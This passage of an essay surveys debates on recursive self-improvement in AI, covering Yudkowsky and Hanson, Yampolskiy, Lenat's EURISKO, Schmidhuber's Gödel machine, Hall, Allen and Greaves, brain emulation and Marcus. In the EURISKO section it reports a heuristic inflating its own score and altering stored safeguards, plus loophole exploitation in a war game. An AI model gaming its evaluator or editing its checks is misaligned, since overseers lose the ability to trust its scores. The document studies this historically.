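Another commenter, Drucker, argued that the parts of a complex program are so interdependent that replacing one usually breaks the rest, and that an AI operating on itself would leave "far more dead AIs than live ones". Others pointed out that telephone switches and network routers accept new components while running. Yudkowsky added that an AI with insight into its own algorithms would not make changes by random testing. He thought a badly written AI without this insight would gain much less from self-improvement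 and would "probably stay inert".

Yudkowsky gave a similar answer about people when a commenter asked whether humans who edited the genes that build their brains would be in the same kind of loop. Although they could edit the genes, he expected relatively slow returns, even without counting the eighteen years it takes a child to grow up, because people know so little about how genes affect brains and because brains are such a messy starting point. He thought a generation with an average IQ of 140 would change society enormously, but not through an intelligence explosion.

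Current language models are more like the AI in his concession than the seed AI, so his argument for fast self-editing does not apply to them. They might still speed up AI research by building successors, as Lermen expects.

### How much there is left to discover

Yudkowsky's argument depends on there being insights for the AI to find. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post written after a later live debate between the two, Hanson considers the main issue to be the size and power of the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking in general. He imagines a scenario in which many such insights exist and a mind has to be restructured to use each one. In this scenario, one team finds a powerful insight and builds an AI around it. That AI finds the next insight faster than all the other teams together, restructures itself and repeats the process, and within weeks it knows more than the rest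 of the world.

Hanson excludes self-modifiable code from these insights because every competing AI team has it. His debate with Yudkowsky was about whether the first team to succeed would gain control of a large share of the world, and a shared advantage cannot put one team ahead. This does not rule out an intelligence explosion in which many teams advance quickly together, which could happen if the ability to rewrite code were enough to make an AI more intelligent. But Hanson's remark distinguishes access to an AI's code from knowing what to do with it, since teams with equal access can still differ in that knowledge.

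In the live debate, Yudkowsky gave six reasons to think that powerful insights remain undiscovered, and Hanson answered each. Yudkowsky first noted that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which might be evidence of some general feature of the brain's design. Hanson replied that the correlation could arise because able people tend to have children with each other, because abilities support one another, or because some chemical resource affects the whole brain. He saw little reason to believe that people with high IQs have a piece of brain architecture that others lack.

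Yudkowsky also pointed to the many known errors in human reasoning, which suggest that a better design is possible. Hanson answered that any mind must balance accuracy against speed and resource use, and that it is unclear how much people's biases harm them in real decisions. As computing gets cheaper, artificial minds can become more reliable without any new insight into architecture.

Two of the reasons concerned chimpanzees, which are close relatives of humans but have been far less successful and could not work as scientists. Hanson attributed human success to culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned more precisely, while free hands and wider ranges made that knowledge more useful. Culture brings only small benefits until it has enough support, so a modest difference between species could have had a huge effect. He added that people with low IQs cannot do the most demanding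 jobs either, though nobody thinks they lack a special architecture. Chimpanzees seem intelligent enough for simple jobs in human society but cannot do even those. Hanson attributed this to temperament, since most animals refuse to take orders.

The remaining reasons concerned research. Yudkowsky noted that the invention of science had allowed progress in many fields, and Hanson replied that science needed enough people in contact with one another, not a different brain. Yudkowsky also noted that researchers who aim at general AI concentrate on architecture. Hanson answered that most AI researchers collect small insights, and that what a small group chooses to study is little evidence of how much it will gain.

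Hanson's answers offer other possible explanations but do not show that they are right. The chimpanzee case remains the hardest for him. Some difference between human and chimpanzee brains presumably made language possible, and his account requires that design difference to have been fairly small.

He also cited studies of innovation, which find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and he expected the same of intelligence because it covers so many tasks. The changes that set humans apart, and later farming and industry, raised the rate of growth instead of producing an immediate jump. He attributed the faster growth to better ways of spreading innovations. Older AI researchers told him that new architectures are almost always rearrangements of old ones. He also argued that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to use existing methods on a larger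 scale, or when people combined many small contributions, as in IBM's quiz-playing system Watson.

The history of language models since then partly supports each side. Developers improved them largely by adding data and computing power, as Hanson would have predicted. But nearly all of them use the transformer, a network design from 2017 that proved useful for text, images and much else. Yudkowsky could call it a general insight, though Hanson could call it a rearrangement of older parts.

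A commenter on Hanson's post argued that the size of the insights may not matter much. The first AI to surpass the best human researcher might have 10 or 100 times as many insights a week, and the team that owned it could pull ahead on small insights alone. This assumes that the AI is many times more productive than the researcher, not just slightly better. Speed or large numbers of copies might make it that productive, provided that it can test its ideas just as fast.

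### A compiler that works on itself

People have been writing self-modifying programs for decades, so some of the argument can be checked. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorts such programs into three levels by what their changes achieve. The lowest is self-modification, which changes the code without improving it. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves this way to escape detection. The next is self-improvement, in which a program tunes itself to a task or an environment but usually keeps the same basic algorithm. The highest is recursive self-improvement, in which a program can replace its algorithm with a fundamentally different one, do so repeatedly, and get better at improving itself each time.

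A program given more memory runs better but does not reach the highest level. To reach it, the program would have to invent a faster type of memory. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that no program was known to work at this level.

Yampolskiy illustrates the middle level with a compiler, an example he takes from the systems theorist Francis Heylighen. A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions for a computer, and an optimising compiler also makes the resulting program faster. Because it is itself a program, it can optimise itself. Yampolskiy supposes that the first pass makes the compiler perhaps 20% more efficient and the second another 3%, for a combined gain of about 24%. After a few more passes, the compiler stops improving.

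A compiler that optimises its own code has complete access to that code, and every improvement goes into the program that makes the next one. It still stops improving, because optimisation makes the compiler faster without changing which inefficiencies it can find. The new version uses the same methods as the old one and soon has nothing left to fix. To go further, somebody would have to add a new method of optimisation, because the compiler has no procedure for finding one.

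The percentages are illustrative, not measured. Yampolskiy connects the example with a general claim that positive feedback always ends in a state the system cannot escape, but this doesn't establish how soon a system will reach that state. An AI could be far above the human level before it stops improving. The choice of a compiler also favours the sceptics, since nobody designed it to learn.

Yampolskiy also points out that improvement is harder to judge in more general systems. A compiler has a clear measure of success, but a change that helps an AI with one kind of work may make it worse at another. Finney had raised the same problem about a single algorithm.

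### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built a program to learn new methods. He had begun with AM, a program from the mid-1970s that looked for interesting mathematical concepts. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language LISP and made new concepts by editing the code of old ones. For instance, it had code that recognised a set whose members are all sets. AM replaced the test for "set" with a test for "list" and got code that recognised a list whose members are all lists, which is also a sensible concept.

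AM chose its edits using heuristics, rules of thumb about what was worth trying. It could not invent good new heuristics for the fields it opened up, and its progress faded. Lenat thought he could solve this by having the program use heuristics to explore heuristics, just as it had used them to explore mathematical concepts. EURISKO, the program based on this idea, was an early attempt at recursive self-improvement, because a better heuristic could help it find better heuristics.

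Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that the first results were terrible "time after time". He came to see AM's success as partly luck. LISP is so close to mathematics that many useful mathematical concepts take only a line or two of code, and a small edit to one often produces another. Heuristics took much more code, sometimes over a page for a single condition, and random-looking edits to that code nearly always produced something useless or worse. AM had run into the same trouble as its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page.

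Lenat fixed this by splitting the heuristics' large blocks of code into dozens of labelled "slots", each holding a small piece of code for one purpose, such as defining new concepts or printing a result. As the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same editing operations again produced a high percentage of good heuristics. Because each slot had a known purpose, a typical format and an expected running time, EURISKO could make meaningful changes to it "almost all the time, rather than almost never".

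This is close to what Yudkowsky meant when he said that a seed AI would know what its parts were for. It supports him in one respect, since the same program, with the same freedom to edit, did far better when it had this information. But the information came mostly from Lenat and his colleagues, who worked for years on a language in which small changes made sense. EURISKO did add to this language, creating about one new type of slot for every seven heuristics. For example, when its descriptions of circuits filled up with hundreds of parts, it split the "parts" slot into separate slots for gates, wires and different kinds of material.

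Some of EURISKO's self-improvement worked. During one experiment it generalised a successful heuristic by changing "and" to "or" in its condition. The new version's condition was met much more often, but the heuristic was useful no more often. EURISKO deleted it, wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, and tracked how well they did. It eventually kept the one against changing "and" to "or" in the conditions of heuristics. In a run of about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful types of slot. None of the heuristics was a powerful new one specific to the mathematics it was studying.

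Lenat also let EURISKO edit its own control code, the part that decided what to work on next, so that the program could improve it. He writes that its attempts "always resulted in bugs", and he blames "an inadequate mastery of programming, of models of learning, and so on". When EURISKO replaced one equality test with a faster but stricter one throughout its code, most of the changes were mistakes and only a few helped. Lenat compares a large program to thousands of pieces in unstable equilibrium, where a random change is likely to cause an error.

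Full access also let heuristics inflate their own scores. H59, one of the first heuristics EURISKO created, quickly reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat's team found that it searched for valuable new conjectures and added its own name to the list of discoverers. The team could not easily stop such tricks, because the heuristics could alter any safeguard stored in the program. They eventually protected a small part of the code from all changes. If a system can rewrite its evaluator, raising its score may be easier than improving its performance.

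EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the national championship of July 1981. Players designed fleets within a budget of a trillion credits, weighing some fifty factors for each ship. EURISKO won, and won again in 1982 under changed rules. Lenat admits that the program had found loopholes rather than principles of naval design. For example, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO gave 101 people to ships that needed 99, and the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Many of its general heuristics about the game remained useful in 1982, but skill at Traveller did little to improve its ability to rewrite itself.

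People often cite EURISKO as a program that stalled, though the evidence for this is fairly indirect. In his 1983 paper, Lenat presents it as working and looks forward to further results. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, trace AM's ultimate limitation to its inability to discover powerful heuristics for new fields. They write that learning heuristics was much harder than expected and that representation, the form in which a program stores its knowledge, plays a crucial role in discovery. A conference paper of the same title, quoted on the blog page *Doug Lenat* (2023), describes finding a suitable representation as a serious bottleneck and states the aim of having EURISKO extend its own vocabulary as it explores new subjects. The AI researcher Ken Haase, who rebuilt EURISKO at MIT, drew a similar lesson in *Discovery Systems* (1987), where he credits Lenat with discovering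 that a program of this type needs a close match between the form of its representations and their meaning. He also observes that AM's early promise did not lead to a generation of automated super-mathematicians. EURISKO certainly never took off, but these papers do not show whether it had reached a fixed limit or its developers had turned to other work.

Hanson cited EURISKO in arguing against Yudkowsky, who respected its architecture more than that of any other AI system. According to Hanson, Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that the main obstacle was a lack of content rather than architecture, since the more a mind knows, the faster it can learn. Lenat went on to build CYC, a huge collection of hand-entered facts. Hanson admitted that CYC still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it may have had too little content or the wrong kind. The 1983 papers only partly support Hanson's account.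 They say EURISKO lacked knowledge, but much of what it lacked was knowledge of how to represent a subject so that small changes would be meaningful, which is at least partly a question of architecture.

### The Gödel machine

EURISKO tried changes and discovered afterwards that most of them were bad. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system that would never make a change before proving that it was useful. He named it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work showed how a formal system can refer to itself. *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber's review of the history and outlook of AI, and *Gödel Machines*, his main paper on the design, describe how it works:

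1. The programmers give the machine an initial program for solving problems, which may be quite poor.
2. They add axioms that describe its hardware, its entire initial code and whatever they know about its environment. They also define a utility function, which states in mathematical terms what the machine should achieve.
3. Part of the initial code, the proof searcher, runs through possible methods of proof. It looks for a pair consisting of a new program and a proof that switching to this program will increase utility.
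4. When it finds such a pair, the machine makes the change. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

The proof must also show that making the change now is better than continuing to search for alternatives. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite "globally optimal", meaning that the machine cannot get stuck with a small improvement when it could prove that waiting for a larger one would be better. Each rewrite is optimal only relative to the axioms and the utility function. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a harmful change.

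In theory, then, the Gödel machine can identify what to change in its own code. Yudkowsky agreed that it involves genuine recursion, but thought the problem was harder than Schmidhuber seemed to believe. Yampolskiy, in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, treats it as a variant of brute-force search through possible programs, which is guaranteed to find a better program if one exists but is not feasible in practice.

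In the classic form of the universal search on which Schmidhuber builds, each extra bit in a program's length halves its share of the computing time. A method of proof that is 100 bits long, about as much information as twelve typed characters, gets one part in 2<sup>100</sup>, or roughly one in 10<sup>30</sup>. If it needs a thousand steps to produce its proof, the search takes about 10<sup>33</sup> steps. A computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would need about 40 million years, and a method that could find a useful proof about a large program would surely be longer than twelve characters. Schmidhuber's guarantees of efficiency concern how the running time grows as problems get larger, and such guarantees can hold even when the constant factors are enormous. The programmers could shorten the search by giving the machine good methods of proof at the start, but they would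 have to know those methods.

Even with a faster search, the Gödel machine would need axioms from which it could prove that a new version of an AI will reason better. It might well prove that one piece of code gives the same answers as another in less time, because that follows from the meaning of the code and the speed of the hardware. The compiler made this sort of improvement. But nobody can write down axioms that imply a different network design will make a language model better at science. Such axioms would amount to a mathematical theory of cognition. The Gödel machine turns such a theory into better programs, but somebody has to supply the theory, or the machine has to learn it by some other means.

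In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber claims that if no rewrite is provably useful, "then humans will not find one either". This is true only if humans also have to prove that a change is useful before making it. AI developers instead try a change on a small model and adopt it if the results improve, without any proof that it will keep working. Yampolskiy reports that the AI researchers Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson insist on experiments because they consider proofs of correctness intractable. The later Darwin Gödel Machine also tests its changes rather than proving that they are useful.

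### Hall on the bootstrap fallacy

After decades of programs that improved for a while and then stopped, many AI researchers came to regard unlimited self-improvement as an illusion, which they called the "bootstrap fallacy". In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) examines this view by asking whether there is a level of ability, which he calls universality, at which a learning system can go on improving itself without limit. If people created an AI as intelligent as themselves, it could presumably create another at the same level, but this would not show that either people or the AI could create something more intelligent than themselves.

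Hall gives three arguments against universality. First, animals learn, but every species has a ceiling, and chimpanzees will never create even a chimp-level AI. Second, people learn in phases and then settle into a fairly stable view of the world, without showing runaway self-improvement. Third, he says that in AI research, programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a fixed area, while more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. He says that AM and EURISKO came closest to the right kind of learning and appeared to work well, but then "ran out of steam".

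The last argument is about inductive bias, the assumptions a learner must make to generalize from the examples it has seen. A system that assumes every relationship is a straight line can learn one from two points, but it will never learn a curve. Stronger assumptions make learning faster but narrow what can be learned. Any system that learns fast enough to be useful is therefore likely to be limited in what it can learn.

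Hall considers the example of the scientific community the most convincing reply. An individual scientist has a limited memory, dies, and may hold on to wrong assumptions for life, but science as a whole has no obvious upper limit. Scientists start from different assumptions, and in time some find ones that fit the part of the world they are studying. Hall mentions Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. He concludes that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that works like a whole scientific community, so unlimited self-improvement is possible.

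He supports this with other arguments that he finds less decisive. Evolution should have stalled with single-celled life, as AM did with its first concepts, but it went on to produce far more complex organisms, so it must have some way of keeping the search manageable. Programmers might discover and copy it. The gap between humans and chimpanzees also suggests to him that humans crossed a threshold to a general ability to learn. Yudkowsky and Hanson disputed much the same evidence.

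The history of science is a good reason to think that missing knowledge need not stop self-improvement forever. People once had no theory of heredity or of the atom, and later found both. A community of AIs could likewise start without a theory of cognition and work towards one. But we can't infer from this how long it would take. Human scientists have studied the mind for well over a century and have only fragments of such a theory. Nor does the fact that science has met no limit so far prove that there is none.

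Hall expected the process to be slow. He guessed that an AI with an IQ of 100 would get a lot of work done at high speed, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. In his view, the feedback could become unlimited only once there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI in 2007. That forecast now looks wrong, since programming is one of the jobs in which AI has advanced furthest. He also expected delay because nobody had a complete and valid theory of mind, and even with one, putting it into software would take years.

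## Must cognition be understood before it can be built or improved?

Hall expected the lack of a theory of mind to delay self-improving AI. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that nobody could build it at all without such a theory. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast that machines would overtake human intelligence and bring about a "singularity" by 2045. Kurzweil relied on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the tendency of information technology to improve exponentially. Allen and Greaves (2011) thought faster computers would not be enough. Somebody would also have to write far more capable software, which they thought impossible "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition".

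They were disputing Kurzweil's date and accepted that a singularity might happen eventually. But much the same reasoning applies to a chain of AIs that design one another:

1. To make a mind more intelligent by design, the designer must know how minds work.
2. Nobody can avoid this by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Cognition is extremely complex, and scientists understand little of it.
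4. Each advance in understanding cognition makes the next one harder.
5. More intelligent AIs would not get better at this research fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty.
6. So the chain from one AI to the next slows down and stalls.

Allen and Greaves argued for something close to the first four steps. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), a summary of their article by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, lists the article's three possible routes to the software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves considered all three unlikely by 2045. The fifth step is needed only when AIs do the research, and they were writing about human scientists, whose brains do not improve when they make a discovery.

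### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves use the term "complexity brake" for the growing difficulty of understanding natural systems. The more deeply scientists study a system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. In a passage in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so that understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Important discoveries also come irregularly, and one of their examples is long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that are active together.

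Some later work on brain tissue is consistent with this view. Freethought Blogs' *Reconstructing a brain* (2015) quotes neuroscientists who had mapped a very small piece of brain in full detail. They could not explain which neurons connect from the overlap of their branches alone. They also warned that a more complete description of a system does not necessarily make it easier to understand. This is good evidence that the brain is complex, but weaker evidence that each step in understanding it will be harder than the last. A good theory can also make a subject simpler, as Newton's did when it replaced separate rules for planets and falling objects.

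Kurzweil published a rebuttal, *Kurzweil responds* (2011), the following week. According to the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), he compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict how a gas behaves even though nobody can predict where a single molecule will go. Similarly, he argued, the overall price and performance of computing follow a smooth curve even though individual projects succeed or fail unpredictably. When vacuum tubes could hardly get any smaller, researchers looked for another technology, and the curve continued.

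The comparison works better for computers than for theories. Computing gets cheaper through thousands of separate improvements, which can average out somewhat, as molecules do. A theory of cognition might depend on a handful of ideas that nobody has had yet, and the price of chips is a poor guide to when someone will have them. The blog post objected more bluntly that Kurzweil seemed to expect people to solve every difficult problem in the future because they had solved difficult ones in the past.

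Kurzweil had a better argument about how complex the brain's design can be. Allen and Greaves claimed that every structure and neural circuit in the brain is unique. Kurzweil answered that this is impossible, because such a design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to describe, and the genome contains the whole design in only tens of millions. So the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns. Kurzweil counted about a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms in the cortex alone. Experience adds a lot of information later, but he pointed out that AI systems can learn too.

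This argument limits how long a description of the brain's inherited design has to be, but not how hard the brain is to understand. A language model's training code is also short, yet someone who knows it by heart still can't explain how the trained network writes a joke. If anything, the genome is some evidence that short instructions can produce a mind without anyone understanding it. This counts more against the claim that designers need such understanding than against the claim that cognition is complex.

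Even if the complexity brake is real, it need not stop a chain of AIs. Suppose the first important insight takes two years to find, each later one takes 50% more work than the one before, and each makes the AIs searching for the next 20% more productive. Each insight then takes 25% longer to find than the last, and the tenth takes about 15 years. If each insight instead doubles the AIs' productivity, each takes 25% less time than the last, and even an infinite series of insights would take only eight years. Allen and Greaves give reasons to think the work grows, but the outcome also depends on how much each insight raises the AIs' productivity. AI Impacts makes a similar criticism of the original article, noting that without comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, it is hard to know whether slow progress and a long way to go mean researchers will miss a particular date.

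### Copying a brain without understanding it

Within days, the writer Lincoln Cannon disputed the claim that copying a brain requires understanding it. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) pointed out that people can scan a system, build a model from the scan and run the model without knowing why the system works. Similarly, someone can photocopy a page in a language they cannot read. If cognition depends on the pattern of activity in a brain and not on what the brain is made of, a sufficiently detailed computer model of the brain, usually called a whole-brain emulation, would think even if nobody could explain how.

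Allen and Greaves had tried to rule this out with a comparison quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. They argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmers would also need to know "how everything functions together". Cannon agrees that a scan has to capture how the brain works as well as its structure, but sees no reason why scanners could not improve enough to do so. He mentions functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which is a poor example because it tracks changes in blood flow through small blocks of tissue, each containing many thousands of neurons, and so cannot show what any one neuron is doing.

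A brain scan could miss a lot. In the BrainFacts interview *Uploading the Brain*, a neuroscientist explains that neurons can change how readily they respond to signals by altering their ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through. These changes happen over periods ranging from a fraction of a second to days. They may be a way of storing memories, and a map of the brain's connections would not show them.

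Hanson gives a more careful version of Cannon's reply. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked him why engineers should be able to emulate brains that scientists cannot explain. Hanson answered that engineers need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the cells together produce thought. He added that scientists already understand a good deal about organs that exchange signals with the brain, such as eyes and ears, and that many of these organs have working replacements.

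He has also answered the comparison with birds. A detailed enough simulation of a bird's body would fly, but engineers built planes instead because the principles of flight were easier to find than a bird was to simulate. This does not mean that people must find the principles of thought before they can emulate a brain.

Much of this disagreement comes from the phrase "how everything functions together". It could mean the rules by which neighbouring parts affect one another, which Hanson agrees a simulation needs, or an explanation of why the whole is intelligent, which a simulation does not need. A weather model calculates how small parcels of air push on each other, and it produces storms even though its programmers never put in a theory of storms. Similarly, an emulation would require knowledge of how neurons work but not a theory of cognition.

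It is less clear how detailed the simulation would have to be. The physicist Richard Jones argued that the basic unit of information processing in living things is the molecule rather than the neuron, and that molecules behave randomly. Hanson answered in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, that one could say the same about muscles, lungs or blood, or about the sense organs that engineers have already imitated. He added that randomness is easy to simulate, and that most people who think emulation is possible expect it to require scans with a lot of chemical detail.

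In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, the technology writer Timothy Lee notes that one computer can easily emulate another because engineers design computers so that people can reason about them. Brains were not designed this way, so he thinks they probably have some features that no computer can simulate efficiently. Defenders of emulation reply that thinking can't depend on too many fine details, because people continue to think after a blow to the head or a moderate dose of a drug that changes how their neurons signal. This shows that the brain tolerates some disturbances, but not that engineers can leave any particular detail out of a model. A drug shifts a whole class of signals in roughly the same direction, whereas a crude model could get each neuron wrong in a different way.

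A more detailed emulation also needs more computing power. Commenters on Overcoming Bias cited Kurzweil's estimate that the brain performs 20 quadrillion instructions a second, and an estimate about 50 times as large, roughly a quintillion operations a second, for a simulation that includes what happens inside cells. Someone who knew which details mattered could leave out the rest and use a smaller computer. Without that knowledge, they could still copy everything they were able to measure and run it on a larger one, so computing power can partly replace knowledge in emulation.

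Nobody has emulated a human brain, and emulation may turn out to require some detail that no scanner can record. Such an obstacle would be a problem of measurement and of understanding cells, and would not show that engineers need to understand cognition first.

### Improving the copy

A successful emulation of an ordinary person would be a human-level AI. But Chalmers points out that emulation is not an extendible method, so its makers would have to know what to change in the copy to get beyond human level.

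A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued against the idea that emulations would improve themselves explosively. Emulations would be "monstrously complex", the commenter wrote, and could improve themselves only if they had deep knowledge of how intelligence works. The commenter expected a hand-coded AI to have cleaner code, because its programmers would have had to understand general intelligence to write it. On this view, emulation may let people build the first AI without understanding cognition, but improving it would still require that understanding. An emulated person with full access to their own simulated neurons would not know which ones to change.

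Emulations could still do a lot without understanding themselves. A computer running 1,000 copies of a good neuroscientist at ten times normal speed would produce 10,000 years of research in a year. None of the copies would be more intelligent than the original, but they could spend that time studying how brains produce intelligence. They could also do experiments that nobody can do on a living brain, such as pausing an emulation, changing every connection of one type, and comparing the result with an unchanged copy. Some changes might help even if nobody knew why, though Yudkowsky's doubts about people editing the genes for their brains would apply here too.

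So emulation could speed up the search for understanding even if it could not replace that search. Whether that would be enough to start an intelligence explosion depends on how many insights remain and how much each one helps, as in the example above. It also depends on how many the copies could find by thinking and simulation alone, without new measurements of living brains.

Another commenter on the same page doubted that a designed AI would be any easier to improve than an emulated brain, because it might consist of a "simple and clean general-purpose algorithm" and an extraordinarily complex model with trillions of parameters. This describes today's language models fairly well. But their developers can use the training code to make a larger network and train it on more data, which has usually produced a better model, while a brain scanner offers no equivalent way to improve an emulated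 brain.

### Which premise language models count against

Developers built language models from scratch, without scanning a brain or working out a theory of cognition. This was the remaining route in AI Impacts' summary, and Allen and Greaves had expected the complexity brake to slow it too. The resulting networks are not copies of a brain either. The science historian Matthew Cobb says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems are nothing like artificial neural networks.

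In 2011, Allen and Greaves wrote that medical diagnosis programs contained immense knowledge of the human body but could not infer that a tightrope walker would have a great sense of balance. In *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a LessWrong forum discussion of their article, one participant suspected that an AI able to make this inference would not be far from "Strong AI", meaning AI with general intelligence like a person's. Language models now make such inferences routinely. People still dispute how close these models are to general intelligence, so the participant may have overrated the test, but the models can make the inference even though no one first explained how people make it.

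This record counts against the first premise, at least if knowing "how minds work" means having a theory of cognition. Engineering knowledge was enough to produce systems that now write most of Anthropic's code. But the record doesn't show that cognition is simple. If anything, language models are a second example of something intelligent in some ways that nobody understands well. The record also leaves open whether AI systems will get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

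Sceptics were not alone in thinking that understanding had to come first. A passage quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] Dreams of AI Design*, a discussion of one of Yudkowsky's essays, advises against giving money to anyone who says that their AI will do something "just like humans". According to the passage, builders should explain what the AI does and why they expect it to work, without using people as their example. The developers of language models could have explained how training works and shown that larger networks predicted text better, but they could not have explained why a network trained to predict text would also learn to translate or write programs. The advice still seems sensible for judging claims about AI, but it would have been a poor way to predict which projects would succeed.

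Kurzweil had noticed the weakness in the premise but made little of it. In his rebuttal he wrote that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight" into how the brain performs similar functions. But he also said he did not propose to simulate a brain without understanding it. He wanted researchers to learn how types of neurons work and how the brain's modules connect, and then use what they found to guide AI. On this point he was closer to Allen and Greaves than to Cannon, who thought people could do without that understanding altogether.

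Allen and Greaves thought that software with broad, flexible abilities would require a prior understanding of cognition, but a good deal of such software now exists without one. Their conclusion could still be right, because they were writing about software that could start a singularity, and no language model has done so. That does not, however, support the reason they gave for it.

A more serious reply is that language models learn from the results of human thinking, including written explanations, proofs and working programs. A model could become quite capable by borrowing these results. In that case, training on text is a bit like emulation. Beyond some point, imitating human writing more accurately would not make a model more intelligent than the writers, and further progress might again require someone to know what intelligence consists of. However, developers also train models by rewarding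 correct answers, including answers that no person has written down, so the human level is not an obvious limit for these models. How far such training can go without an understanding of cognition depends on what trial and selection can find.

### Critics who think that principles are missing

Since language models appeared, some critics have accepted that people can build useful AI without understanding cognition, but still think that present systems lack some principle of intelligence that more data and computing power will not supply. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best known of these critics, holds that language models will never reach general intelligence on their own because they lack symbolic logic, models of the world and formal reasoning. He favours "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

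A program that contains the rule for multiplication can multiply numbers of any length. A network trained only on examples may not learn the rule, so it may do well on short numbers but make mistakes on longer ones. Critics see the same weakness in other work. AI systems do best in areas like chess, mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and worse on tasks that differ from their training.

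Allen and Greaves claimed that understanding cognition had to come before capable AI. Marcus claims that one type of AI has a ceiling, which is harder to refute because it is compatible with years of rapid progress below that ceiling. His claim could also matter more for recursive self-improvement, since a series of language models, each designing the next, might improve for a long time and then stop at a limit they all share.

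The differences between neural networks and brains give some support to the idea that networks are missing something. In the Quanta Magazine article, the neuroscientist Christof Koch calls the brain "the most complex piece of active matter in the known universe". The article adds that people have compared the brain to telephone switchboards, supercomputers and neural networks, but that no machine has matched it. Brains are the only clear examples of general intelligence, so a system built very differently might lack something essential. It might equally achieve the same things by other means. Planes fly without flapping their wings, and comparing them with birds did not reveal in advance which features of a bird mattered for flight.

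The psychologist Steven Pinker questions whether there is a single quantity called intelligence that an AI could have more of. Yudkowsky cited the correlation between mental abilities, and psychologists call the common factor behind it general intelligence, or *g*. In *Comments on General, Artificial, and Super-Intelligence*, Pinker defends *g* as a measure of differences between people but considers it "completely irrelevant to AI". He describes it as a statistical construct with no theoretical foundation, and thinks it has little to do with how cognition works, except as an overall measure of how efficiently a brain processes information.

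If Pinker is right, an AI can't learn from IQ research what to change to become more intelligent. But developers have not relied on *g*. They measure how well a model predicts text or performs particular tasks, and they can improve those scores without assuming that a single quantity underlies them all. Pinker's argument mainly undermines the expectation that a gain on some tasks will bring a similar gain in the ability to do AI research.

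Marcus's objection needs a different answer, and one is that the missing parts need not be inside the network. A language model can use a calculator, write and run a program, or send a proof to software that checks every step, so the scaffold can supply exact rules where the weights do not. Marcus could reasonably take this as support for combining networks with symbols, though it also means that developers can add the symbolic part with ordinary engineering. But if the missing part is a good model of the physical world, no existing tool supplies all of it.

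Developers might also find a missing principle before anyone can explain it. They adopted the transformer because it worked well in experiments, and they still have no theory that predicts everything it can do. Another design found through experiments could overcome a limit that critics now attribute to language models.

The models might help to find the missing principle. If they write code and run experiments for people working on neurosymbolic AI, that research should go faster, even if Marcus is right that a language model can never be generally intelligent on its own. A missing principle would then delay recursive self-improvement but not necessarily prevent it. The models' help would be most useful where a quick test can separate good ideas from bad ones. But a new type of design often performs worse at first than one that thousands of people have spent years improving, so an AI that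 kept only the changes that raised its scores could discard the principle it needed.

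## Improving a system by trial and selection, without understanding it

Developers could adopt the transformer before anyone could explain its success because they could test it. The main reply to the sceptics generalises from cases like this. A process that produces many variants of a system, measures each one and keeps the best can improve the system even if no person or machine could have predicted which variant would perform best. If AI systems can improve one another in this way, recursive self-improvement may not need the knowledge that the sceptics say is missing.

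### Evolution, gradient descent and the bitter lesson

In his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*, the biologist Richard Dawkins described a simple program that had to produce the line "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including spaces. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, there are 27<sup>28</sup>, or about 10<sup>40</sup>, strings of that length, so typing at random would be hopeless. The program instead copied a random string many times with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the target, and repeated the process with that copy. In one run it needed only 43 generations. But Dawkins had stored the target line in the program, which compared every copy with it. He pointed out that natural selection has no such target; organisms just leave more or fewer descendants.

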